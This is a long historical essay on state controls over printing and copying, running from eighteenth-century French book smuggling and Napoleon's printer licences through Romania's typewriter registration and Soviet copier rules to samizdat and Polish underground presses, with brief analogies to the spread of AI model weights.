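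Provincial booksellers had little reason to protect the Paris guild's monopoly. Colbert's settlement had ruined much of the printing trade outside Paris, and the guild held most of the privileges for new books. Many provincial booksellers therefore bought from abroad, and some were also the officials who signed the customs permits. By limiting printing at home, the crown had given foreign printers a market and a network of agents. A limit on presses inside France could do little to stop these imports. Controls on AI models within one country face the same difficulty when developers release models abroad.

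Darnton has guessed that more than half of the books circulating in France between 1769 and 1789 came from foreign presses. Nobody kept the records needed to calculate the true share.

### The order of June 1783

The French government had more success when it focused on how books were transported. On 12 June 1783 the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered customs officers to send all imported books to the Paris guild for inspection, wherever their buyers lived. He wanted to keep out *libelles*, scandalous pamphlets about the queen and the court. French exiles were printing some of these in London, and he had already sent agents, including a police inspector, to buy off or kidnap the writers.

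A crate from Geneva to Lyon now had to travel by way of Paris, and the detour could cost more than the books were worth. The order also moved the job of clearing permits from friendly provincial dealers to their main competitors. Booksellers in Lyon said they had stopped importing, ending a trade of 2,000 quintals a year. In Lille, crates rotted in the customs house. By 1785 the STN had stopped trying to reach Paris through smugglers in five towns, and its French business never recovered.

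Smugglers could still cross the mountains, but they then had to avoid inspectors who patrolled inside France and received a share of whatever they seized. That was too slow and risky for a business that depended on sending waggonloads of books down the main roads.

Banderier (2020), in *Imprimeurs*, instead concludes from the STN's history that forbidden books always reached their readers in the end, even if the authorities intercepted some copies. Some certainly got through after 1783. The STN told a Paris contact that it did not know what routes other publishers in Neuchâtel, Lausanne and Bern were using, which implies they had found some. But a publisher that loses most of its sales has suffered a real setback, and Darnton believes the whole foreign trade was depressed for at least two years. His evidence comes mainly from one cautious firm and from booksellers petitioning against the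 order, so the damage may have been smaller elsewhere.

Vergennes's order had harmful effects that he probably did not intend. It hurt dealers in legal books, who depended on exchanges with foreign publishers, and it may have contributed to a fall in French book production that year. It may also have pushed struggling dealers towards more dangerous goods, because these brought higher profits. The STN seems to have sold more *libelles* after 1783 than before. But the police had evidently seized a good many of these pamphlets, because the revolutionaries who took over the Bastille in 1789 found a large collection of them there.

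### How much of the trade was forbidden?

Darnton's 1995 book *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Prerevolutionary France* used the STN's order books to work out which illegal works the French were buying. Simon Burrows and a team at the University of Leeds later entered all the STN's recorded sales in a database. It covers over 400,000 books and about 4,000 titles, according to *French Book Trade database*, an account from the British Society for Eighteenth-Century Studies. The database marks the works on Darnton's list of prohibited books, so historians can compare them with everything else the STN sold.

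Members of the Leeds project have used it to question how well one publisher's trade represents the whole market. In *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (2013), Curran challenged Darnton's reading of the archive. In *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, Burrows and Curran asked whether the STN was a typical European publisher or a provincial firm with mainly Swiss concerns.

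Darnton, in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe*, called the database "wonderful" but disagreed with the approach behind it. Most of the STN's customers placed one or two trial orders and then bought elsewhere, so he thinks adding up every sale gives a misleading picture. For example, the STN sold fourteen copies of Voltaire's *Candide* in Moscow and St Petersburg and none in Spain or the Low Countries, where other publishers supplied the market. Darnton prefers to study eighteen French booksellers who ordered regularly. Their orders cover 1,145 titles, both legal and illegal.

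His sample is better suited to measuring French demand, but the underlying problem remains. The STN did little business in Paris, carried few Catholic books and got its most dangerous titles by exchange from smaller publishers in Geneva, so its records can't be used to determine what share of French reading was forbidden. They are much stronger evidence of how the smuggling worked, because the smugglers wrote to one another about routes, prices and losses.

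### Napoleon's licences

The revolutionaries of 1789 freed printing from the guild and the royal censors, but governments began to restrict it again within ten years. In August 1808 Napoleon's advisers in the Council of State considered whether to limit the number of printers. *Discussions qui ont eu lieu dans le Conseil d'État* records that they had two competing drafts, one from the interior minister and one from the police minister.

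Napoleon's decree of 5 February 1810 limited the number of printers and required each to hold a personal licence, called a *brevet*. It also made censorship official, although it described the new controls as "guarantees" for authors, printers and the administration. According to *Marché du livre, censure et littérature clandestine dans la France* (2006), Napoleon insisted on dividing book censorship between two rival administrations.

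The printer Jules Delalain later published the decrees that followed. His *Historique de la propriété des brevets d'imprimeur* shows that the government set the final number of printers for Paris in February 1811 and arranged compensation for those it had closed down. Ministers also set numbers for the departments, including the Nord and the Rhône. The restored monarchy kept the system in a law of October 1814.

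In 1852, after Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte had seized power, a decree extended control to the ownership of small presses. People who did not print for a living could afford these presses, which the limit on printing businesses did not cover.

Some evidence suggests that printers in this period refused work out of fear. *La presse libre selon les principes de 1789*, a pamphlet written after 1852, was hard to get printed because of its preface. The writer cut the preface and remarked that the people needed to publish a book now had no danger to share with its writer. Two newspapers had already printed extracts without being punished. This fits the idea that licensed printers censored their customers out of caution. But the writer did not say what they feared, and it could have been prosecution as much as the loss of a licence.

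Evidence from the eighteenth century also supports this indirectly. Darnton found that privileged publishers mostly kept to traditional books, while new and risky ones came from the underground. But printers with a comfortable monopoly might have preferred traditional books even if nobody had threatened to take it away. Some guild members also joined the illegal trade, so the threat did not restrain everyone.

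### Printers defend the limit

Limiting the number of licences made them valuable, and their owners came to see them as property. This made the limit hard to abolish. When the liberal politician Benjamin Constant proposed freeing the trade in 1830, another deputy proposed an amendment requiring new printers to compensate the existing ones. The Chamber of Deputies rejected the amendment, but the limit survived. In 1848, Pierre Leroux tried to end what he called the printing monopoly, and two more deputies tried in 1851. In 1868, members of the legislature proposed several more amendments on compensation.

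Delalain's collection, published in 1869, was part of this campaign. He dedicated it to his fellow printers and included legal opinions and statements from chambers of commerce about printers' rights. The government had opened an inquiry into the licensing system that September. Napoleon had introduced the system to make printers obedient, but by then it had given them a financial reason to want it kept.

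The trade became free in 1870, the year Louis-Napoleon's empire fell. The press law of 29 July 1881, reproduced in République française's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse*, confirmed this in its first article: "L'imprimerie et la librairie sont libres" (printing and bookselling are free). Its second article still required printers to put their name and address on most of what they published or be fined 5 to 15 francs.

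## Registered typewriters and locked photocopiers in communist states, 1950 to 1989

Typewriters went on sale in the United States in 1874, four years after France stopped licensing printers. With carbon paper, a typist could make several readable copies at once, and a stencil duplicator could turn one typed page into hundreds. A government that wanted to control copying by controlling the machines now had to watch offices, schools and private homes as well as printing shops. Several communist governments tried this after the Second World War. Romania's rules are the best documented.

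### Romania's first register

Romania's communists took control of printing before they turned to typewriters. A decree of May 1949 required a new Press and Publications Office to approve every newspaper, magazine, poster, theatre programme and book. The terms appear in the Internationale Juristen-Kommission's *Die Zensur* (1955), part of a lawyers' collection of documents from communist states. The Office also had to approve the sale, import and export of printed matter. This was pre-publication licensing on the old English model, and it had the same weakness, because people who printed anonymous leaflets did not submit them for approval.

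On 9 July 1950 a further decree in communist Romania required owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the militia, or police. According to a one-page CIA report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), officials wanted to take the machines away from people they did not trust. They were worried about leaflets attacking the government, calls for sabotage, and the insulting letters that party officials kept receiving.

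The CIA marked this information as unevaluated, and its informant may have been guessing at the motives. But the report describes a register that would serve mainly as a list of typewriters to confiscate. It does not mention samples of type, which the militia would have needed to trace a leaflet to a particular machine.

### Decree 98

Romania's government, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, tightened its controls again with Decree 98 of 28 March 1983, which covered typewriters, copiers and the materials for making copies. By 18 April the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe had covered the new restrictions in its *Situation Report* (1983) on Romania. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* (1983), a humorous essay, reports that the decree took effect on 28 April and that its stated purpose was to stop people typing anti-communist leaflets. Leaflets had also worried officials in 1950, and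 the first register had evidently not eliminated them.

Under the decree, a private person needed the militia's permission to own a typewriter. The militia could refuse anyone who had a criminal conviction or whose behaviour it considered a danger to public order or state security. Owners could not lend their typewriters and had to bring them in for checking. A 1986 article in the *New York Review of Books*, excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2022), describes owners taking their typewriters to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys.

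The power to refuse people on grounds of behaviour gave the local militia wide discretion. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe's *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983), an article in a Hungarian émigré magazine, reports that the police gave permits to "loyal citizens" and took typewriters without compensation from people they regarded as enemies. The magazine was not a neutral source, since it was campaigning against Ceaușescu's treatment of Hungarians in Transylvania. However, its account fits the terms of the decree and what the CIA's informant had expected in 1950.

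### From the factory to the scrapheap

On 11 May, the interior minister, George Homostean, issued detailed instructions for state factories, offices, shops and other organisations. An American government translation, *Rules for Registration of Typewriters, Copiers* (1983), contains all eighteen articles, which cover a typewriter's entire lifespan.

Factories and shops that made or sold typewriters had to register with the local militia. A shop could sell a typewriter to a private person only if the militia had certified in writing that the buyer was allowed to have it. Second-hand shops had to record the seller's address, the document proving the seller's right to the typewriter, and the buyer's name. These rules covered much more of the second-hand trade than England's 1662 Act had.

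Organisations that already owned typewriters had 90 days to send the militia a list, in three copies, with the brand, serial number and type of each machine. The list had to include broken typewriters and those kept as historical objects. Organisations had five days to report a new typewriter. When a typewriter moved to another building or another organisation, both the sender and the receiver had to report the move within five days. If one disappeared, the organisation had 24 hours to tell the militia.

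At the start of each year, every organisation also had to take a sample of each typewriter's print. Somebody typed all the letters, figures and symbols, then a passage of the organisation's choosing that used the whole keyboard in capitals and small letters. The organisation took a new sample whenever it bought a typewriter or had one repaired. The employee in charge of secret documents kept the samples for five years, even if the typewriter was no longer in use. If a typewriter went to another office, its samples from the last five years went with it.

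The rules on repair helped keep the samples useful. Repair shops needed the militia's authorisation and could accept only typewriters with proof of registration. They had to record the owner's address and which letter, figure or symbol they had repaired. Without that record, someone could have typed a leaflet and then had a damaged letter replaced so that the next sample didn't match it.

To discard a typewriter, an organisation had to have it taken apart in front of a commission that included a member of the militia. The militia then collected the metal arms that carried the letters, and the rest went for scrap. This stopped people from building an unregistered typewriter out of old parts or fitting old letters to another machine.

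Copiers were subject to similar reporting rules. Anyone who made, imported or sold them had to send the militia a monthly list, and an organisation that bought or built one had five days to report it. The instructions named Xerox machines, Gestetner stencil duplicators and older devices. Organisations also had to lock up and keep records of rubber letters, stamps, metal alloys and printing pastes, from which someone could have made a simple press.

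These controls depended on honest reporting by thousands of managers and clerks. Most offices had little to gain from hiding a typewriter, and the presence of the secret police discouraged it. According to the 1986 article that Far Outliers reproduces, an officer had a permanent desk in virtually every business. But a person who planned to type leaflets had good reason not to register a typewriter, much as the owner of the Marprelate press had ignored the English register of 1586.

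### Matching a page to a typewriter

In most typewriters, each letter sits at the end of a thin metal arm. When the typist presses a key, the arm swings up and strikes an inked ribbon against the paper. Typewriters of the same model print almost identically when new, but use and accidents gradually make each one print differently.

An examiner with an anonymous page begins with the typeface and the spacing between letters. These differed between manufacturers, so they can narrow the search to one make or a few models. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had a picture catalogue of typewriters for such searches, the *Schreibmaschinen-Bilderkatalog als Hilfsmittel für die Fahndung nach Schreibmaschinen* (1984). It belonged to the department of the Leipzig office that watched churches, cultural life and the political underground. The pictures could also have helped an officer recognise a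 suspect model on somebody's desk.

Next the examiner looks for damage and poor alignment. A bent arm prints its letter too high, too low or at a slant. Part of a letter may be worn or broken off, and dirt can fill the loop of an "e". Any one of these faults is common, but few typewriters share the same six or seven. If a sample from a typewriter shows the same faults as the page, and the examiner can explain any differences, the page probably came from that typewriter. The idea was already familiar to Victorian readers. Time quotes Sherlock Holmes's remark that a typewriter has "quite as much individuality as a man's handwriting".

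The method requires a sample from the typewriter to compare with the page. A new typewriter may have too few faults to distinguish it from others. On the bottom sheet of a stack of carbon copies, the letters are often too blurred to show small defects. Typewriters keep wearing after the police take a sample, which is one reason to take a new one every year. Some electric typewriters carry all their letters on a single ball or wheel, which the typist can change in seconds. Similarly, later changes to an AI model's weights can erase the patterns that identify them.

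Even a perfect match identifies only the typewriter. In an office where twenty people had access to it, the police still had to find out who had used it. This helps explain why the Romanian instructions allowed only designated people to use a typewriter, and why the decree banned private lending.

Once police in a communist state had a suspect, they could link a document to a typewriter without a register by comparing it with the suspect's old letters. The FBI did this in the case of Alger Hiss, a former US State Department official convicted of perjury in 1950 after denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet agent. Its examiner compared typed copies of the documents with old letters from the Hiss household and concluded that they came from the same typewriter. Hiss's lawyers found a Woodstock typewriter, number N230099, and later argued that somebody had built or altered it to frame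 him. More than thirty years afterwards, Time could still joke that nobody had proved what part the Woodstock had played.

A register is most useful when there is no suspect, but then someone has to search it. Romania's fingerprint records suggest how much work that involved. The CIA's *Dactylographic Services in Rumania* (1951) describes a civil fingerprint office with seven staff, several million prints and no sorting machines. Finding one print could take up to a day, even though fingerprints, at least, can be sorted into standard classes, of which this office used twelve. The militia took over the office in 1951 because some officials had been withholding the prints of relatives and friends.

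Typewriter samples would have been harder to search, because nobody had an equally simple way to classify worn letters. Under the 1983 instructions, each organisation kept its own samples, so an investigator with an unsigned leaflet would have had to collect samples from one office after another or start by guessing where the leaflet came from.

### Copying rooms in the Soviet Union

Soviet controls on copying grew out of the rules on state secrets. In March 1948 the government issued a 47-page manual that required every enterprise to have a secret department, later called the First Department. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) explains that this department worked under the enterprise's director but had direct contact with the security ministry. Once secret information was on paper, officials concentrated on where the paper was, who had it and where it could go.

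Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* uses archives of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, to show that First Departments received, registered, reproduced, distributed and stored all secret documents. An engineer who wanted a copy of a secret report therefore could not simply make one. Typists who worked on secret documents needed security clearance, and the KGB approved clearances for the three main levels of secrecy. From 1962 the officers who ran informers in a factory also decided which of its employees could see the most secret papers, so an employee's access depended partly on what colleagues had told the KGB.

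Lezina found these departments in bakeries, dairies, meat plants, sewing factories and state farms, not only in weapons plants. Their instructions grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987, not counting the forms. Up to 70 per cent of the legal rules in force in the late 1980s were secret, so even a routine administrative document might need special handling.

Employees often could not tell which documents these were. Glavlit, the main censorship agency, kept a secret list of everything banned from print, which ran to 183 pages by 1987. Siddiqi notes that people who had never seen the list tended to assume that it banned more than it did. A manager deciding whether to let someone copy an article had good reason to be just as cautious.

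The Interior Ministry, which ran the ordinary police, also controlled copying machines, licensing them through the same permit system as firearms, explosives and poisons. An organisation with a permit kept its copier in a locked room and appointed someone to operate it.

The Soviet Union might have had its own photocopiers much earlier. *The Red Web* (2015), by Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, draws on an interview with the physicist Vladimir Fridkin, who built a copier in Moscow in 1953 after reading about the American invention. His superiors were delighted. When he moved to the Institute of Crystallography, he took the copier with him, and colleagues came to his room to copy articles from foreign journals. A few years later, the woman who handled KGB matters at the institute told him he could not keep it, because visitors might use it to copy forbidden material. Workers broke it up,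 and a plate from inside it became a mirror in the women's toilet.

This is one man's memory of events some sixty years earlier, but it suggests how the officials at the institute thought about risk. They had no evidence that anyone had copied a forbidden text, and they could have locked the room or kept a log, but they destroyed the machine because of what someone might do with it.

By the 1980s Soviet offices had Western copiers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, published in September 1987, gives an account by an American journalist who worked at the newspaper *Moscow News*. The paper had six Xerox machines in a back office, out of sight, with young clerks to run them. Anyone who wanted a copy had to take the material to the head of the office that put the paper together, who looked it over and signed a permission.

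The journalist got round the rule several times by smiling at the clerks. Members of staff let themselves into the locked room after hours to make copies for their own use. They did this even though the personnel chief's door had a padlock with string and sealing wax on it while she was on holiday, and a colleague reported that a KGB man worked on the third floor.

*Moscow News* was an unusual Soviet workplace. It employed foreigners, and by 1987 the government was loosening its control of the press. Similar behaviour at a missile factory would have been far more dangerous. But the case shows a weakness of any locked copying room. Staff have the best chance of getting in, and the clerks guarding the machine have to keep working with them.

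### Did the KGB have a sample from every typewriter?

Writers often repeat the claim that the KGB held a type sample from every typewriter in the Soviet Union. Something like this is plausible for office typewriters. The First Departments already supervised the typing of secret papers and worked with the KGB, and some accounts say they sent it details of their organisations' typewriters.

The claim is much weaker for typewriters kept at home. Soviet shops sold portable models to private buyers, and a First Department had no authority over what its employees kept in their flats. People who typed samizdat, the texts that Soviet readers copied and passed on privately, relied heavily on these typewriters. KGB officers did compare typed pages with typewriters they had seized or with letters from people they suspected, but they did not need a national collection to do so.

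Decree 98 may have helped to spread the idea. Western newspapers and magazines reported the Romanian rule widely in 1983, and readers could easily have assumed that the Soviet Union, with its larger secret police, did the same. But even Romania, a much smaller country with an explicit law, let its offices keep the samples from their own typewriters. A complete Soviet collection would have taken far more work, and the evidence for one is poor.

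### Rules in East Germany and Poland

East German officials also treated copying as a political matter. The Ministerium für Nationale Verteidigung regulated the army's printing and duplicating with an order dated 7 February 1983, *Ordnung Nr. 010/9/003.- Das Druckerei- und Vervielfältigungswesen in der NVA* (1983). It issued the order in its series on political work, which also included the rules for the army's political officers, and amended it within six months. Soldiers were already under military discipline, so the separate rules for duplicators suggest that the army took these machines seriously.

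Poland's rules focused more on the premises and the customer. Under a regulation in the official journal, Dziennik Ustaw (1984), an applicant for a printing permit had to give the machines' serial numbers, a floor plan of the workshop and proof of where the machines came from. The last requirement made it harder to use stolen or smuggled equipment in a licensed shop. Printers had to keep the papers for each job for two years and their order books for ten, compared with six months under Britain's 1799 Act.

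These records could help the Polish police find out who had ordered a leaflet from a licensed printer. But by 1984 Poland also had many printers who had never applied for a permit, and the records were no help with them.

### Few recorded arrests

There is little evidence that typewriter registers led the police to people who wrote anonymous texts. The Romanian instructions explain in detail how to collect samples, and the Leipzig catalogue shows that Stasi officers searched for typewriters, but neither records a successful search. Police files may contain cases that historians have not yet published, so nobody can yet calculate how often the method worked.

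A Romanian owner could evade the register by hiding a typewriter. Carmen Bugan's memoir *Burying the Typewriter* (2012) describes how her father typed pamphlets against Ceaușescu at night on an illegal typewriter and buried it in the garden each morning. The militia did not know the typewriter existed, so it had no sample to compare with the pamphlets. Bugan's father went to prison after he drove to Bucharest in 1983 and staged a one-man protest in the street.

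Such a system could also deter people without arresting them. An owner who had typed out the alphabet for the police would have hesitated to use the same typewriter for a leaflet, and might have refused to lend it to a friend. People who did not want to ask the militia for a permit presumably went without a typewriter. Such deterrence leaves no court records. It could have prevented a good deal of copying, or mostly affected cautious people who would never have typed a leaflet anyway.

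The registers also gave the police a simple charge, because they could show that a typewriter had no permit much more easily than they could prove who had written an anonymous letter. A missing permit, like a missing licence under England's 1662 Act, would have been useful to the authorities even if no examiner ever matched a page to a typing sample.

### The end of the controls

The Soviet government gave up its controls on copiers in 1989, when newspapers were already printing much of what people had once copied in secret. In October the *Los Angeles Times* reported the Interior Ministry's decision under the headline "Soviets Free the Dreaded Photocopier". Romania kept Decree 98 until its revolution. Ceaușescu fled Bucharest on 22 December, and the new government repealed the decree four days later, along with other unpopular laws such as the ban on abortion.

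New office equipment was by then making typewriter samples less useful. In 1987 *The Christian Science Monitor* found editors at the Soviet news agency Tass working at screens, though *Moscow News* had no immediate plans to buy computers. A computer can print the same text on any printer connected to it, in whatever typeface the user chooses, and a laser printer has no metal letters to bend or chip. Manufacturers later made colour printers add tiny dots that identify the machine, which gave investigators another way to trace a page.

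## How underground publishers copied texts in the Soviet Union and Poland

In the 1970s the Soviet and Polish governments had similar powers over copying. Both censored texts before publication and restricted printing equipment, and the Polish state also controlled the sale of paper. Yet, as Bertram reports in *A Community in print*, Poles had issued more than 6,500 uncensored books by 1989, while people in the Soviet Union still made most samizdat on typewriters, a few copies at a time.

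### Carbon paper and cameras

To make several copies at once, a Soviet typist stacked thin sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and hit the keys hard. *Underground News in the USSR* (Brown, 2017) quotes the translator John Crowfoot as saying this usually made six copies. The Moscow Times (2011) gives a range of five to ten. Readers passed their copies to friends, and some typed out a new set first. Those who retyped a text sometimes edited it, according to the magazine Triple Canopy.

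Retyping a 200-page novel at ten minutes a page would take more than thirty hours. Photographing it was quicker. A standard roll of film had 36 frames, so three rolls could hold the novel at two pages a frame. The photographer could print the pages at home or pass on the negatives, some of which still survive. A photograph also reproduced the text exactly, without a new typist's mistakes. If police compared its letters with a typing sample, they could trace only the original typewriter. But making prints required a darkroom and a lot of photographic paper.

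### The arithmetic of retyping

Suppose each typing produces k legible copies, and a share p of the people who receive one retype the text. Each round of retyping then multiplies the number of new copies by k × p, so that number grows if k × p is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If k is 5 and p is 0.3, each round produces 1.5 times as many copies as the one before. If the first typist makes five copies, readers make about 290 ten rounds later, bringing the total to about 850. If p is instead below 0.2, so that fewer than one reader in five retypes the text, each round is smaller than the last and copying eventually stops.

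This is only an illustration, since nobody measured p, and it must have been much higher for a one-page petition than for a novel. Readers' social circles also overlapped, so many later copies would have gone to people who had already read the text.

The calculation does not include the number of typewriters in the country. Several friends could share one typewriter, so registering or confiscating typewriters lowered p only when a willing reader could not find another to use. Fear and effort could discourage any reader, including those who had a typewriter. In this example, the text stops spreading if the police frighten off just over a third of the readers who would have retyped it.

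The Soviet authorities punished people for typing. Corti's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* describes a Moscow trial in January 1968 at which Vera Lashkova received a camp sentence for helping to type two collections. At least 700 people signed petitions for her and her three co-defendants. Many signatories then lost their jobs or university places, which must have made other readers more cautious.

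Fear of punishment does less to stop a text from spreading when people have machines that make more copies. If a duplicator prints 500 copies, the text survives as long as one recipient in 500 reprints it. For a computer file, such as an AI model's weights, one person willing to share it may be enough.

### Books and broadcasts from abroad

Some texts reached Soviet readers through another country. In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. The dissident historian Andrei Amalrik gave a typescript of it to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of an Amsterdam newspaper. A *New York Times* correspondent had already turned down a copy, thinking it was a forgery. The Dutch newspaper printed the essay in July and few people noticed, but the *New York Times* published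 it two weeks later and made Sakharov famous. A Russian-language newspaper in New York soon printed it too.

Émigré publishers in Paris, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and New York also printed typescripts as Russian-language books. Readers called these books *tamizdat*, from the Russian for "there". Travellers smuggled some of them back into the Soviet Union.

Radio reached many more people. In autumn 1968 Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, began a regular programme that read samizdat documents aloud. By the end of 1971 its staff had prepared 3,000 documents for broadcasting. Corti says that émigrés, campaigners and scholars sent the station most of its texts, usually as photocopies, and rejects a historian's claim that it ran its own smuggling network.

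Corti concludes that more Soviet citizens heard samizdat on the radio than read it. He wrote for the station's research bulletin, so he was not a neutral observer, and he gives no audience figures. But his conclusion is plausible because typescripts circulated mainly among educated people in large cities, while a broadcast could reach a remote town. Listening behind closed doors was also safer than keeping a typescript. One Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975 said he relied on foreign radio because samizdat never seemed to reach him. Jamming could make the station hard to hear, but rules about typewriters and copiers did not affect its broadcasts.

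### The *Chronicle of Current Events*

The best-known samizdat periodical was the *Chronicle of Current Events*, which reported on political trials, prison camps and other abuses. Its first editor, Natalia Gorbanevskaya, was a poet and translator who typed well. She dated the first issue 30 April 1968 and devoted most of it to the trial of Lashkova and her co-defendants.

The *Chronicle* did not print an address or its editors' names. A reader with news gave it to the person who had supplied the copy, and that person passed it back along the chain. The editors asked readers not to try to identify anyone further along the chain, so that someone who talked under interrogation could name only a few people. The system depended on editors and readers trusting the right people.

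Several people who worked on the *Chronicle* were scientists, and they wrote in a deliberately dry style. They corrected mistakes in later issues, partly to keep the Soviet press from accusing them of lying. Their coverage depended on whom they knew. They received little news from Latvia or Azerbaijan, and their only regular reports from Central Asia were about Crimean Tatars living there in exile.

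New issues went out along the same chains. According to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, the editors and their helpers typed one top copy and five carbons. They gave each to a trusted person, who made and passed on more copies in the same way. Vera Chalidze, a young Muscovite who retyped issues, told Brown she found the work exciting but was always afraid of being followed when she carried a copy. American and Canadian diplomats helped take issues abroad, where a New York publisher reprinted them as books. Radio Liberty gave new issues priority over other material.

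The KGB knew about the *Chronicle* within six weeks of its first issue. The Bukovsky Archive's *The changing nature of samizdat* lists a KGB memorandum of 11 June 1968 that names Gorbanevskaya and two others as distributors. The police arrested her in December 1969, and the authorities later confined her in a psychiatric hospital, but her colleagues kept publishing.

The next arrests did more damage. In 1972 the KGB arrested two contributing editors, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, and threatened them with the death penalty. Both broke down. Investigators also threatened to arrest any new editor, and no further issue appeared until May 1974, when three colleagues called a press conference for foreign journalists, gave up their anonymity and handed out the issues they had held back. The police arrested one of them, Sergei Kovalyov, later that year, and a court sentenced him to seven years in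 a labour camp.

The *Chronicle* continued for another eight years. In 1980 the KGB confiscated issue 59 just before it was ready, but the editors still produced issue 60. The last issue to circulate was number 64, dated June 1982. The series ended when its last editor, Yuri Shikhanovich, was arrested in November 1983.

All these interruptions came from arrests, threats or a seized manuscript. A shortage of typewriters does not seem to have stopped any issue. Even after the KGB knew who some of the organisers were, it needed fifteen years to close the *Chronicle*, because new people kept agreeing to take over.

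### What the KGB counted

The KGB counted samizdat texts and the people who produced them. Bukovsky Archive's *Changes in samizdat* (2016) translates a report that KGB chairman Yuri Andropov sent to the party leadership in December 1970. Andropov wrote that more than 400 studies and articles on political, economic and philosophical subjects had appeared since 1965. He said samizdat had consisted mostly of fiction five years earlier. His officers had identified about 300 people who produced uncensored texts in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities.

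The report does not estimate the number of copies, which the KGB probably had no way of knowing, and it does not mention typewriters or copiers. Andropov relied on prosecutions and warnings, and asked party officials to find ways to counter the ideas.

According to a KGB (1975) memorandum, Soviet courts sentenced 1,583 people for anti-Soviet speech between 1967 and 1975, compared with 3,448 in the previous nine years. These figures cover every kind of anti-Soviet speech, so they do not show how many people went to prison for samizdat.

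KGB officers used warnings far more often. This "prophylactic" work, as they called it, usually meant summoning people for a conversation about what would happen if they carried on. Between 1971 and 1974 they dealt with 63,108 people this way, or nearly 16,000 a year, about ninety times the average number of sentences. Andropov was defending his methods against criticism from French and Italian communists, so he had reason to present them as mild and effective. But the figures fit the arithmetic of retyping, because a reader who stops typing after a warning lowers p as much as one in a labour camp, and a warning takes fewer police resources.

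Police pressure could also lead underground publishers to expand. The Wende Museum's *Samizdat and Surveillance* argues that Jewish publishers responded to surveillance by recruiting more helpers and moving some of their work out of the big cities. Some of this expansion might have happened anyway, because more Soviet Jews hoped to emigrate.

Soviet controls kept the number of copies of banned writing small and made each copy risky to own, though determined readers could still get them. The controls also prevented anything like the mass uncensored press that developed in Poland.

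### From typewriters to duplicators in Poland

Polish dissidents had duplicators before 1976, but only briefly. Doucette's *Books Are Weapons* (2017) describes a group called Movement, whose supporters stole stencil duplicators from government offices in 1969. They printed several issues of an underground paper before the police arrested some of them in June 1970 for planning to blow up a Lenin monument.

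The lasting change in Poland came in 1976, when a group of intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to help workers whom the government had punished for protesting against price rises. KOR followed the Soviet model with its first periodicals, asking readers to retype them. Some members wanted to continue this way, because retyping gave every reader something to do and mass printing might provoke the police into crushing KOR. Younger activists wanted to print in quantity, and they prevailed.

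Underground publishing in Poland began with very few machines. Dissidents from Lublin smuggled in a small duplicator in the spring of 1976, and activists in Warsaw later bought four more at a US embassy sale. By 1977, underground publishers were producing separate papers for workers and farmers.

The typist cut the text into a waxed stencil, and the printer wrapped the stencil round the duplicator's inked drum. As the drum turned, it pressed ink through the cuts onto sheet after sheet. Other printers used silk-screen frames, which were slower but easier to make. They stretched fine cloth over a wooden frame, laid a stencil against it and pushed ink through by hand, one page at a time. An amateur could build the frame at home, so the police could not trace it through a factory's sales records.

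Paper was often harder to get than a machine. A Polish activist interviewed by the press-freedom website Journalism is not a Crime said publishers had to buy paper from places that were not supposed to sell it, then move it to a secret address, though few of them had cars. Printers also improvised ink, and a history professor was nicknamed "Lord Comfort" for promoting a method that used a detergent of that name.

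Underground publishers did some of their best printing on the government's own presses. In autumn 1977 the publisher NOWA had 3,000 copies of a novel by Tadeusz Konwicki printed secretly at a state printing house. Other publishers later did the same, and workers in many places printed illegal papers after their shifts. Volunteers in hidden print shops sometimes stayed inside for days so nobody could follow them there. Others carried the finished copies away in heavy rucksacks.

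Publishers charged for their work, so readers helped pay for the next title. But publishers still depended on volunteers, who did not always do as they were told. In the doctoral dissertation *License: The Prefigurative Politics of Polish Dissident Social Media Activism, 1976-1990*, Wciślik (2017) reports that printers in Kraków rewrote a news item about a local strike because they thought the Warsaw editors had got it wrong. Printers of another paper threatened to strike over an article about the American invasion of Grenada.

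### Print runs and titles

The library of Poland's parliament (Sejm Library, 2019) counts at least 35 underground publishing houses by 1980. That August, strikes forced the government to accept Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew to about ten million members. For sixteen months its branches could publish openly, and readership grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands and then millions. When the government imposed martial law in December 1981, publishers went underground again, and the first illegal papers appeared almost the next day.

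Print runs ranged from a few copies to more than 50,000. The most widely read paper was probably the weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze*. The collection *Duplicator underground* includes an interview, titled "Fifty thousand copies", with two of the men who ran the paper's printing from October 1984. Typists using carbon paper would have had to type each issue more than 8,000 times to produce 50,000 copies.

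By 1989 Poles had produced between 5,500 and 5,800 uncensored newspapers and magazines, in addition to books. The Soviet Union had about seven times as many people but just over 300 magazines, according to Bertram's figures. Czechoslovakia had about 900 books and 80 magazines, and Hungary and East Germany had a few dozen publications each.

These totals don't measure how much people read. *The Independent Press in Poland, 1976-1990* (Kantorosinski, 1991) counts one-page bulletins as periodicals, and many Soviet texts circulated outside any magazine. Even so, differences in counting can't explain a gap this large.

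### Money and machines from the West

After the government imposed martial law, Polish émigrés organised a steady supply of equipment from the West. Mirosław Chojecki, who had founded NOWA and was abroad at the time, organised one route. *Émigré Networks, the National Endowment for Democracy, and American Support to Solidarność* (Domber, 2009), a draft conference paper that draws on interviews, describes how he had presses taken apart and hidden in lorries bringing charity aid to Poland. Activists collected and reassembled the pieces. Another émigré, Irena Lasota, emptied containers of chocolate syrup, filled them with printing ink and posted them in food parcels.

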